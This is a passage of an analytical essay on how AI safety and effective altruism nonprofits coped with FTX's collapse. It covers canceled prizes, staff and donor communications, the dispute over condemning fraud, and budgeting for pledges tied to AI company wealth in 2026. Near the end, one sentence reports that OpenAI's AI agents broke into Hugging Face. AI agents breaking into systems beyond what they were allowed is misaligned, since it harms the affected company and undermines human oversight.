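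Pace answered that it is easy to find people who will accept money but hard to get them to do specific, difficult work. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams already existed. His answer is a fair objection to treating 17 or 31 new people as equal to ten experienced ones, but neither side had measurements of how much the offices helped.

Pace also argued that the offices had not taken money from other projects, because two funders with billions of dollars could not find enough work to support. This argument was out of date for most of the period he was defending, the offices' last six months, which began in late September 2022. About seven weeks later, one of those funders collapsed and the other paused most new grants. From then on, money spent on the offices was much more likely to be money another group needed.

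Few nonprofits could follow his advice. Lightcone expected a funder to keep paying. A group with six months of cash and a funder that will decide in the eighth month might reasonably run its program at half cost. This may be less efficient, but at full cost the group would close before the funder decided.

### Programs that organizers canceled, postponed or shrank

Nobody seems to have compiled a list of the AI safety programs that FTX's collapse ended, so the known cases are those that organizers or participants mentioned in public. Most of these are prize competitions. A sponsor can cancel a competition without laying off staff, although entrants may already have done weeks of unpaid work.

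The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize had offered awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million. After resigning, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described having spent a couple of weeks on research for an entry and planning to spend another five. Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy would hold in 2023.

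The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, also canceled a competition for ways to measure AI safety. Its *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* had promised at least $100,000 and up to $500,000, with money from the Future Fund's regranting program. An organizer confirmed that FTX's collapse had ended the funding. In March 2024, the center's *$250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024) announced a new contest for safety benchmarks, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences.

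Autocast, a competition to build AI systems that forecast world events, was delayed, but it is unclear whether lost money was the reason. The competition offered $625,000 in prizes, and its $100,000 warm-up round was due to end on 10 February 2023, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. By 31 December 2022 its website gave a date in June, as an entrant complained (hrosspet (2022), in *Competition deadline changed?*). The same entrant asked whether the prize money came from FTX (hrosspet (2022), in *Source of funding*). The organizers replied only that they were waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision, and that the Center for AI Safety would pay for a $125,000 round if necessary. They added that Open Philanthropy might want to attach the competition to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, later in 2023, which could also explain the delay.

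#### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organizers froze $255,000 they had already received from FTX in case of a clawback, and in June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. The FTX money would have covered those salaries, which come to $252,000 at the camp's rate of $7,000 a month per person. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organizers ran the next edition as volunteers.

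Participants would have noticed the cut much less than the organizers did. The eighth camp ran online on its advertised dates, 4 March to 18 June 2023, and 14 teams took part (AI Safety Camp, 2023). For the ninth, the organizers opened applications for 29 projects, and about 150 people took part. The organizers had absorbed the cut themselves and could not do so for long. In January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) that they had no personal savings left to run another camp unpaid.

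The camp was short of money partly because other funders who could have replaced the FTX money chose not to. Open Philanthropy turned down the camp's short application for replacement funding in early 2023. The organizers thought that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs, and that their public criticism of its support for AI companies had not helped. An evaluator for two other funders told them he was not very interested in most of the camp's projects.

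Commenters on the January appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, disagreed about what these refusals meant. One put the chance that the funders had a good reason at more than 30%. A former participant replied that he had little confidence in the funders' judgment, and that he might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp. Another alumnus thought the camp had less impact than MATS but cost perhaps a fiftieth as much. FTX's collapse seems to have caused the budget shortfall, which probably persisted because funders had doubts about the camp.

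#### Programs that continued

Some projects got new funders. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize, after inviting applications from grantees affected by the collapse. The Center for AI Safety still taught newcomers in 2023. The Future Fund had paid for a summer course in machine learning safety in 2022, and posts by Oliver Z, a member of the center's staff, advertise an online introductory course from 12 June to 14 August 2023.

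At least one fellowship grew. PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and law into AI safety for three months. Its organizers report that it accepted 18 fellows in the summer of 2023 and added a six-week residency in Prague, with office space and accommodation. A program short of money would drop a residency early, which suggests that the shortage did not reach every part of the field.

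## Telling staff, candidates and the community

Organizations then had to tell people what they had decided, and each audience needed different information at a different time. Staff needed to be told first whether they still had jobs, what the jobs would pay and how long the money would last. Candidates needed to know, before they resigned from another job, whether the role still existed. Users of a program needed a closing date early enough to make other plans. Donors needed to know the size of the funding gap but could wait a few weeks for an accurate figure. Journalists and FTX's customers wanted to know how much FTX money an organization had taken and what it would do with that money.

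Staff sometimes needed to hear about possible layoffs before managers knew whether new grants would arrive or FTX money would have to be returned. The invented nonprofit in the inventory had $550,000 in mid-November and spent $125,000 a month. Without a new grant, its money would last until late March, and it would have to give two months' notice by late January. If it also had to return its $200,000 of FTX money, it would run out in early February, and notice would be due in early December. A manager who waited until Christmas to tell staff would have missed the earlier deadline. An employee deciding whether to look for another job needs to know both possible notice dates and when a funder is likely to decide.

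Candidates often had to ask which roles were on hold. When Rethink Priorities announced that it had mainly paused hiring for three teams, it didn't list the roles. About six hours later, a reader asked which positions were on hold there and at other longtermist organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wildeford replied within seven minutes but could speak only for Rethink Priorities, so anyone applying elsewhere would have had to ask each organization separately.

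### How legal risk limited what organizations said

In mid-November Shakeel Hashim, head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), warned EA Forum readers that they would hear much less from EA organizations than they wanted. He explained that lawyers might examine anything said by people with even a loose connection to FTX, that organizations did not yet have the facts, and that their staff were overwhelmed. CEA's *Media attention on EA again* repeated the legal warning for community members whom journalists might contact.

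During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and messages and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers for the FTX estate could compare a director's public post with emails from the previous summer. People easily confuse what they knew in July with what they read in the news in November, and an honest mistake might look like concealment. Even a witness who did nothing wrong may have to pay a lawyer.

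Comments about what an organization had known were especially risky. If a director posted that colleagues had doubted Bankman-Fried's honesty for months, the estate could quote the post against any later claim that the organization had accepted his money in good faith. When Rowe and colleagues disclosed that Rethink Priorities had held an internal exercise in August 2022 about losing its FTX funding, they added that no non-public information about FTX had prompted it. That statement made the exercise harder to mistake for a sign of inside knowledge.

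A nonprofit that waited for the legal danger to pass before speaking could have been silent for years. On 25 October 2023, almost a year after the bankruptcy, FTX asked the court to subpoena the Center for AI Safety for information about at least $6.5 million FTX had sent it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments to between May and September, and quotes the estate's complaint that the center had rejected its request.

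Habryka objected to this caution in the comments on Hashim's post. He thought CEA and similar organizations were mainly protecting themselves, and that the movement should accept a few hundred hours of legal proceedings in order to learn from what had happened. An anonymous commenter saw no urgency, except for grantees who had to make financial or career decisions. Habryka replied that many more people faced such decisions, because almost everyone working in the movement, or wanting to, had plans that depended on future funding.

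The information that staff, candidates and the community needed most urgently seldom carried the most legal risk. An employer can tell a candidate that a role is on hold without discussing what its directors knew about Bankman-Fried. Its cash position is more sensitive, because publishing a large reserve reassures staff and donors but also shows the FTX estate that the organization can afford to repay. Telling only staff reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the estate might obtain internal messages through discovery.

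Silence also damaged relationships, although the community had other grievances too. Effective Ventures later acknowledged that some people had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by leaders and institutions in effective altruism, and concluded that it was worth giving more context where possible.

### Four public statements

The table compares the statement by Rowe and colleagues, ARC's note about its grant, the fundraising appeal in the Center on Long-term Risk's annual review, and Lightcone's message announcing that its offices would close.

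| | Rethink Priorities, 23 November 2022 | ARC, 2022 | CLR, 8 December 2022 | Lightcone, 26 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names FTX | Yes | Yes | No, refers to "recent events" | Yes, as a reason for losing trust in the community |
| Cash position | "Stable", with no figure | $1.25 million set aside, no total | Six months of runway | Not given |
| Job security | No layoffs or pay cuts planned | Not given | Voluntary pay cuts | Not given |
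| Hiring plans | Mainly paused in three teams, with one round continuing | Not given | Slightly larger team if it met its highest fundraising goal | Not given |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers examining clawbacks, no other significant risk known | FTX money "morally (if not legally)" belongs to customers or creditors | Not discussed with its finances | Not given |
| Next update | More on funding within days | When it has a clearer picture | No date, but hopes for clarity within months | Meeting with users the next day |

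The table has gaps partly because the organizations were writing for different audiences. ARC was explaining one grant and Lightcone was addressing people who used its desks, so neither had much reason to describe its hiring plans. The comparison is more useful for showing what a particular reader could learn.

Staff and candidates learned the most from Rethink Priorities. Its statement used the word "stable", but that did not tell employees how many months of pay the organization could afford. Outsiders could not have worked out from the statement that it had roughly ten months of spending in hand. Rethink Priorities also said it planned to avoid layoffs, but did not promise to.

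Rethink Priorities kept its promise of an early update. About 31 hours later, it published its funding gaps by research area. The figures below assume no growth and 18 months of reserves at the end of each year.

| Area | Needed by the end of 2022 | Needed by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1.4 million | $3.7 million |
| Longtermism | $0.7 million | $3.4 million |
| Global health and development | $1.8 million | $3.2 million |
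| Surveys and research on the EA movement | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Worldview investigations | $0.21 million | $0.34 million |
| Total | $5.3 million | $12.7 million |

Donors could see from these separate figures that the longtermism department, which included the AI governance team, was fairly secure for the moment but would need almost five times as much by the end of 2023. Rethink Priorities warned that the figures were rough estimates. A few days later, its director of development announced that it was looking for new board members to improve its financial and legal oversight.

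CLR gave donors the most useful single figure, its runway. It had six months left and a target of nine, so donors could judge how urgent the appeal was. They could not tell from the phrase "recent events" whether CLR had lost FTX money, another donor's money, or both. This mattered because a donor might not want a new gift to go towards repaying the FTX estate. CLR may have chosen its wording for legal reasons or to protect a funder's privacy.

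ARC's note was the clearest about what would happen to the FTX money. ARC wrote that other supporters would fill the gap, which suggested that its work was safe, but it didn't mention jobs or say when it would post an update. When ARC returned the grant in 2024, it added the news to the same page, where readers of the original note could find it.

### The dispute over condemning fraud

In the sentence of Rethink Priorities' statement that attracted the most attention, its leaders wrote that they "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms condemn any potential fraud" or misuse of customers' money and trust at FTX. Seven hours later, Habryka objected in the comments on the post by Rowe and colleagues that the leaders didn't know enough to say this and didn't really believe it.

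Habryka pointed out that fraud includes small offenses. If regulations contradicted each other, a minor fraud might be an exchange's least harmful option, or a well-meaning junior employee might commit one by accident. He would not condemn either in the strongest terms, and he doubted that Rethink Priorities' leaders would. He had often discussed with others in the movement when deception is justified, such as lying to Nazi officials to protect people in hiding. He also distrusted joint statements, because a group can say "we" believe something that none of its members believes.

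Habryka's criticism was unfair in one respect. He put "unequivocally condemn all fraud" in quotation marks, but the leaders had written only about FTX, as Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities pointed out. Habryka replied that this limit made little difference while so much about FTX was unknown. His objection to "any potential fraud" still holds, because nobody outside the company could know on 23 November that every fraudulent act there, however small, deserved the strongest condemnation. He had less basis for saying what the leaders believed, since they could have been thinking only of the missing billions and meant what they wrote.

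A commenter called Jason defended the wording as suitable for a public statement. He argued that journalists usually quote only a sentence or two, so each sentence has to represent the organization fairly by itself. He added that very cautious wording can also mislead, since mild disapproval would have understated how strongly the leaders felt.

Jason was right about how journalists use statements, but a short sentence doesn't have to exaggerate. When a reader asked Habryka for an alternative, he suggested the leaders say they "strongly condemn the misuse of customer funds and trust" at FTX. His full sentence has 14 words, compared with 23 in theirs. It would be just as easy to quote and still conveys strong feeling.

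Habryka's version was also flawed, because it left out "potential" and so stated as fact that FTX had misused the money, although no court had yet ruled on this. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022) had instead said that if Bankman-Fried and other executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had acted against the principles of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities could have written that it strongly condemned the apparent misuse of customers' money. That wording would have been accurate and short enough for a newspaper.

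Zhang mainly defended the post as an organizational update. Six of its seven paragraphs dealt with money, hiring, legal exposure and risk management, which he thought mattered more to funders, collaborators and future employees than the condemnation did. Habryka replied that most readers cared more about the condemnation and would refer back to it more often.

Zhang was right about what the post contained, but most of the discussion below it was about that one sentence, although Habryka had started the argument himself. An organization that wants readers to notice its hiring plans could put them first or publish its moral judgment separately.

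The two sides also disagreed about who would be misled. Habryka expected readers to feel betrayed if Rethink Priorities later defended an FTX employee accused of a minor, justifiable fraud. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thought most people would understand the sentence to mean that stealing $8 billion from customers is bad. Habryka agreed about the typical reader, but still thought it slightly more likely than not that most of the movement's most engaged members would feel betrayed.

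Shah was more concerned that exaggeration makes an organization's words less informative. He would be more likely to ignore a future condemnation from Rethink Priorities than one from Habryka. This is a better reason to change the sentence than the risk of betrayal. Readers who learn to discount "strongest possible terms" may also discount the practical parts of the post, such as the assurance one paragraph later that the organization is financially stable.

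### How Lightcone told its office users

Lightcone's message announcing the closure of its offices is a rare internal announcement that outsiders can read almost in full, though it went to users of the offices and not to employees. Pace posted it on 26 January 2023 in the offices' Slack, a workplace chat service. He had already interviewed the leaders of the resident organizations and some of the other users. The interviews gave early warning to those with the most to move, but they also meant that some users knew weeks before others.

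The message began with the decision and the closing date, then gave Habryka's reasons in his own words. Pace invited users to have lunch with four members of the team the next day, discuss the reasons in one Slack channel and their future plans in another, or fill in an anonymous feedback form. He particularly wanted to hear about downsides of the closure that Lightcone had not noticed, and asked anyone it put in a difficult position to get in touch.

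In the channel about reasons, one user asked how providing an office could be harmful, and Habryka answered at length with his criticisms of the community. Few users needed this discussion to find a new workspace, and Lightcone kept it in a separate channel, which let people question the decision without burying the practical information.

Two or three weeks after telling users, Lightcone copied the announcement into a discussion thread on LessWrong, where Pace wrote that he hoped to publish a fuller review at some point. He removed the link to the feedback form. When a reader noticed, another explained that the form was for people who had used the offices and that, because it was anonymous, nobody could filter out strangers' answers.

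About a month later, Lightcone published its reasons too. A team member explained in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the team was still working through its thoughts and did not feel ready to write a polished account. They thought it important to share their reasoning anyway, and the existing messages were a version they could all agree to publish quickly.

This was probably better than waiting for an account they might never write, and it let outsiders see what users had been told. But it was less convenient for readers who had never visited the offices. One later reviewer complained that the post opened with statistics about a space that no longer existed and left its more lasting points about AI and community building until the end.

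Neither the original message nor the published post explained Lightcone's cash position, although the organization ran out of money in early 2023. A commenter asked about the morale and economic security of the people who ran LessWrong. The reply, which was more about the site than its staff, was that Lightcone was very unlikely to reduce its investment in LessWrong substantially, though funding was scarcer after FTX and some things might change.

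Lightcone later gave donors much more detail. In its fundraising appeal, it reported spending about $6.25 million over the previous year on renovating its campus, $2.25 million on the offices and its other leased spaces, and $1.2 million on LessWrong. It estimated that the renovation had raised the property's value by $3.2 million. Employees wondering about their pay would have wanted at least a summary of these figures in January, though office users did not need them to plan a move.

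### What staff and applicants have said

No AI safety nonprofit is known to have published the email or meeting notes in which it told its staff about the loss of FTX money. First-hand accounts from people applying for jobs at the time are just as hard to find, so how well managers handled these conversations is mostly unknown.

Zhang gave one of the few inside accounts. He didn't help draft Rethink Priorities' statement, but he read an earlier version and thought that "strongest possible terms" didn't really make sense. He said nothing, which he later called a mistake. He explained that he often felt a phrase was not quite right and would seem nitpicky if he mentioned it every time. An organization that shows staff a draft could make it easier for them to object by asking which sentences they think are untrue.

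His comment shows that at least one employee outside the drafting group saw the text before the public did, but not whether all staff saw it or whether they had already heard about the hiring pause in a meeting. Another employee, Holly Elmore, wrote that she was very proud to work for an organization so careful with money and risk. Both commented under their employer's announcement, where an unhappy or frightened colleague would have had good reason to stay silent.

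There is no comparable account from the staff of the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) who took voluntary pay cuts. In the review that disclosed the cuts, CLR reported that it did not measure morale. Its impression was that morale varied a good deal between individuals and depended more on personal factors than on trends in the organization.

Grantees have left slightly better evidence because some of them ran their own projects and could write freely. One example is Magnuson's account in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*.

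### Trust in the community afterwards

*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, produced by Rethink Priorities with CEA, gives a rough picture of how much the wider community still trusted its institutions in December 2022. Large majorities of the 1,312 respondents tended to trust each of the three organizations in the survey, with trust highest for Open Philanthropy, followed by 80,000 Hours and then CEA. However, 31% of respondents had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting people at FTX and Alameda. About 47% agreed that the community had responded well to the crisis so far, and 21% disagreed.

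The survey didn't test any of the four statements or measure trust in ARC, CLR, Lightcone or Rethink Priorities itself. Its respondents may also have differed from the community as a whole. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed that year's main EA survey agreed to answer the questions about FTX, and the other 300 respondents came through a separate link. Angry people may have been more willing to take part, or may already have left the community.

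Later evidence was less reassuring. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, October 2023) found a broad decline in other public measures of the movement's activity after the collapse. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again that winter, 41% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership", and 22% disagreed. These results reflect the fraud and everything that followed it, so they cannot show how much trust better communication would have saved.

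## Budgeting for promised money before it arrives

A nonprofit can prepare for some of the decisions described so far while its donor still looks healthy. Before FTX failed, Rethink Priorities discounted promises from cryptocurrency donors when it forecast its income, and in August 2022 it rehearsed losing the FTX money.

### Rethink Priorities' precautions

Rowe and colleagues explained that Rethink Priorities had always treated pledged or expected cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than others in its fundraising forecasts, because the sector was volatile. They did not say how large the discount was or whether teams had to apply it in their own plans. A cautious forecast offers little protection if managers still plan work around the full amount, and three of the organization's teams had based their strategies partly on FTX funding.

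In the August exercise, one of its regular crisis simulations, the organization considered the possibility that FTX funds would no longer be available. The leaders said they ran it because FTX's funding was large and important to them and because cryptocurrency projects often fail. Any grantee could have reasoned the same way from its own accounts and public knowledge of how often crypto companies collapse.

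After the bankruptcy, the leaders thought they could have told other effective altruists more about how they had assessed these risks. A warning in August would have given other grantees up to three months to postpone a lease or ask for their next payment early. A grantee that publicly discusses how its donor might fail may lose the donor's goodwill, but publishing the method without naming the donor would have avoided this. A forum reader asked in January 2023 for a write-up of the exercise, but Rethink Priorities does not seem to have published one.

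The exercise probably saved some time. Within two weeks of the Future Fund team's resignation, the leaders had announced which teams would pause hiring. But they did not name any decision they had changed after August. In November the organization still planned to open longtermist research roles in December. It may also have built up its savings for reasons unrelated to FTX. It is unclear whether the exercise covered demands to repay old grants, a risk that lawyers were still studying in late November.

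The leaders doubted that any change to their risk management would have caught this problem. They were probably right about the fraud, which professional investors had also missed. But a nonprofit can work out what it would do without a donor's money even if it can't predict why the donor would fail.

### What a discounted pledge can tell a manager

Suppose a group has $1.2 million in cash, spends $200,000 a month and has a pledge of $1.8 million. Its runway is 6 months without the pledge and 15 with it. If managers think the donor has an even chance of paying, they might count half the pledge, which gives 10.5 months.

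The donor will either pay or not, and neither outcome gives the group a runway of 10.5 months. The weighted figure is still useful for fundraising. If the group wants 15 months of funding, it needs $3 million and can expect $2.1 million on average, so it should try to raise another $900,000. If each new prospect also has only an even chance of giving, the group should approach donors who could give $1.8 million in total.

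Weighted runway is a poor guide to whether the group can afford a lease. Suppose it is considering a nine-month lease at $20,000 a month. With the rent included, its weighted runway is about 9.5 months, so the lease looks affordable. If the pledge fails, the group runs out of money after about five and a half months and still owes about $71,000 in rent.

For a commitment like this, the group can write one budget with the pledge and one without, and set a date for choosing between them. If it owes staff two months' notice, it has to choose by the end of the fourth month. A payment due in the fifth month would arrive after that decision, so the group should ask for an earlier payment date or part of the money now.

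Weighting pledges by their probability works better when many donors decide separately. If the $1.8 million consisted of ten pledges of $180,000, each with an even chance of being paid, the group would receive between three and seven of them about 89% of the time. Its runway would then be between 8.7 and 12.3 months, and 10.5 would be a reasonable estimate. This assumes that one donor's failure to pay does not make the others more likely to fail.

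### Donors whose wealth moves together

Suppose two donors have each pledged $900,000, and each has a 10% chance of failing to pay. If the failures are independent, the chance that both donors fail is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If both donors hold the same asset and would fail only when its price collapsed, that chance is 10%.

| Outcome | Runway | Chance if independent | Chance if wealth moves together |
|---|---|---|---|
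| Both donors pay | 15 months | 81% | 90% |
| Only one pays | 10.5 months | 18% | 0% |
| Neither pays | 6 months | 1% | 10% |

The average loss is $180,000 in either case, so a forecast that only weights each pledge by its chance of being paid would come out the same for both. The group is more likely to get all its money from the donors whose wealth rises and falls together, but it is also ten times as likely to get none.

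Real donors usually fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crash that would stop both donors from paying, and each has about a 5% chance of failing for some other reason. Each donor's total risk is still about 10%, and the chance that both fail is slightly over 5%. Adding ten more donors who would fail in the same crash could not bring the chance of losing everything below 5%, but adding one donor with a 10% risk unrelated to the crash would reduce it to about 0.5%.

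AI safety groups had some of this problem in 2022, because Open Philanthropy's capital fell along with Meta's share price in the same year that FTX failed.

### AI company wealth in 2026

By late 2026, AI safety groups were again expecting large gifts from people whose wealth came from one young industry. The AI company Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many of its 5,300 employees could make large gifts. The money will go to many causes, and it is too early to know how much will reach AI safety.

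Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also has ties to these companies. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, although he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what those companies were worth. Redwood Research, which never received its $6.6 million Future Fund grant, is an example. Coefficient Giving now funds it with a grant that Stan put at $36 million. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate.

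#### The chance of a crash

Austin Chen, who works on the grantmaking platform Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. Chen (2026) published the questions as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* a week after Anthropic's listing. The first is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

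Chen also asked how much AI safety's funders would lose in a crash. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, would clearly suffer. He suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, also had a lot of their wealth tied to AI.

If Chen is right, the field would have less help in an AI crash than it had in 2022. After FTX failed, its grantees could turn to Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn later helped advance the money for Lightcone's settlement. In an AI crash, both funders could become poorer while many more groups were applying to them. One commenter added that Anthropic employees seemed to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, in which case donors with no AI shares would lose money too.

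Another comment on the list expressed less concern about a crash, because funding might be worth much less in that world. If AI progress had stalled, researchers would have more time to make AI safe, and a year's delay in their work might do less harm. That may be true for the field as a whole, but a nonprofit would still owe its staff wages. AI companies could also lose their value while AI kept improving. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favor of another AI system.

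#### What a crash would do to a pledge

A fall in share prices can shrink a gift without canceling it. If the $1.8 million pledge in the example were a fixed number of shares, an 80% fall would leave $360,000, and the runway would be 7.8 months instead of 15. A pledge of a fixed dollar amount is safer, since a donor with $20 million of shares would still have $4 million after the fall, enough to cover the pledge. Once a group receives shares, it can avoid further losses by selling them promptly.

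Cameron Meyer Shorb, who sat on Rethink Priorities' board when FTX failed and now runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expected midsize donors to play an unusually large role. Having many midsize donors protects a group if one of them changes their mind, but protects it much less from a crash if they all hold Anthropic shares.

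Matched gifts have the same weakness. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, a post on the EA Forum, says Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one. Pollard reported that the company matches donations in shares. If an employee gives $450,000 of shares and the match adds $1,350,000, the whole $1.8 million depends on one person's decision and one company's share price.

Donors from one company may also share opinions. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a forum discussion from before the listing, raised the concern that these donors would probably be pro-Anthropic. One commenter, who favored a global ban on superintelligent AI, did not expect much new money for the work they thought most valuable. A group that campaigns against AI companies should probably count on less of this money than other groups, whatever the share price.

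#### The comparison with 2022

Nathan Young, who had helped start the forum thread that tracked FTX's collapse, thought the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) set the fraud aside and asked what the Future Fund and the wider community had got wrong. He thought they had done too little to investigate large donors, and that Coefficient Giving should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own backers, however uncomfortable that would have been. Chen replied that the major errors were failures to act.

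Regrants can arrive quickly, but in 2022 they came with no promise of renewal. Some newer funding doesn't either. On Lightcone Commons, a platform where Lightcone now helps donors find grants and share their cost, donors commit no money in advance and can leave at any time. A group that wins a grant in one round therefore can't count on another when it budgets for the next year. If it hires someone on a one-year grant, it is in much the same position as a Future Fund grantee was in 2022.

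### Expanding early or waiting

The case for expanding before promised money arrives is that growth takes time. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households and does not work on AI safety, spent months looking for the main obstacles to rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones, so it secured investments to build a phone supply chain. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told Pollard that he felt "cautious optimism" but could not foresee the future.

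Finding and training people is more likely to be what slows an AI safety group down. Anschell (2026), in *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA*, argued that organizations would need to hire quickly to use new money well. He advised them to consider how they could expand before funders asked them to, and to test new ideas with small experiments. He thought funding for effective altruist causes was more likely to grow more than eightfold between 2025 and 2028 than to fall short of doubling.

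Funders are also asking for ambitious plans. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to start large AI safety initiatives. Groups also have reason to hurry if they expect very powerful AI soon, because work that starts in 2029 may be too late. Even if the founders' pledge lost 80% of its value, about $22 billion would remain, more than 100 times what the Future Fund had committed by September 2022. A small share of the $22 billion would still be a lot of money for AI safety.

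The first reason to wait is that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis also told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to give away everything they planned to. Anschell himself warned that a huge amount depended on the decisions and changing wealth of a few donors, and suggested that organizations check with funders directly.

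Even if the donors give, someone has to decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work for AI safety, and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or at least $17 million to $33 million each on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, with so few grantmakers, much of the new money might take years to reach projects. A nonprofit that correctly expects some of this money could therefore still run out of cash before it arrives.

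Optimism about funding has misled the effective altruism movement before. In *EA and the current funding situation*, written before FTX failed in 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, called for more ambition and more projects that could grow with funding. He also warned against extravagance. The advice was reasonable if the money was real, but groups that took on fixed costs in response were in trouble by the end of the year.

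If the example group keeps spending $200,000 a month from the start of December 2026, its $1.2 million will last until the end of May 2027, by which time many Anthropic employees should be able to give. If it doubles its spending immediately because it expects their gifts, it will run out of money at the end of February, probably before most of those employees can sell any shares.

A three-month pilot project at $20,000 a month would cost $60,000 and shorten the group's runway by about nine days. The group could also write job descriptions, keep in touch with good candidates, and seek money for this preparation from a funder that wants it to grow. These steps would provide much of the benefit of expanding early, and the group would lose little if the gifts never came. It should wait until the money is in its account before making permanent hires or signing long leases, unless it could afford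 them without the new gifts.

### How a market crash differs from fraud

A crash in AI shares could hurt a group still waiting for money much as FTX's failure did. The two cases differ more for a group that has already been paid. FTX's grants came largely from customers' deposits, so the bankruptcy estate could demand them back. A donor who gives away their own shares and later becomes poorer normally has no right to reclaim them, so the group would not have to set cash aside for repayment.

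A nonprofit might still have to repay a gift if the donor goes bankrupt. The 1998 exception for charitable gifts might not protect a gift from someone giving away most of a sudden fortune, who may have no usual pattern of giving. It also would not protect Anthropic's matching shares, because they come from a company. But unless the donor intended to defraud creditors, the creditors would generally have to show that the donor was already in financial trouble when making the gift.

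A crash in Anthropic's share price would also be easier to watch for than FTX's collapse was. FTX was a private company, and it went from the first damaging news report to bankruptcy in about ten days. Anyone can check Anthropic's share price on any trading day. A group could decide in advance, for example, to stop hiring if the price fell by 40% and to recalculate its budget without any gifts of AI shares. This rule would be little help if the group had already signed its contracts, and the price could fall before its board had time to meet.

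Small nonprofits have almost no chance of detecting a fraud that professional investors miss, but they can plan for its effects. In August 2022, Rethink Priorities considered the possibility of losing one donor's money. An AI safety group in late 2026 would also need to consider the possibility of simultaneously losing every donor whose wealth depends on AI and, separately, of having to return money it had already spent.
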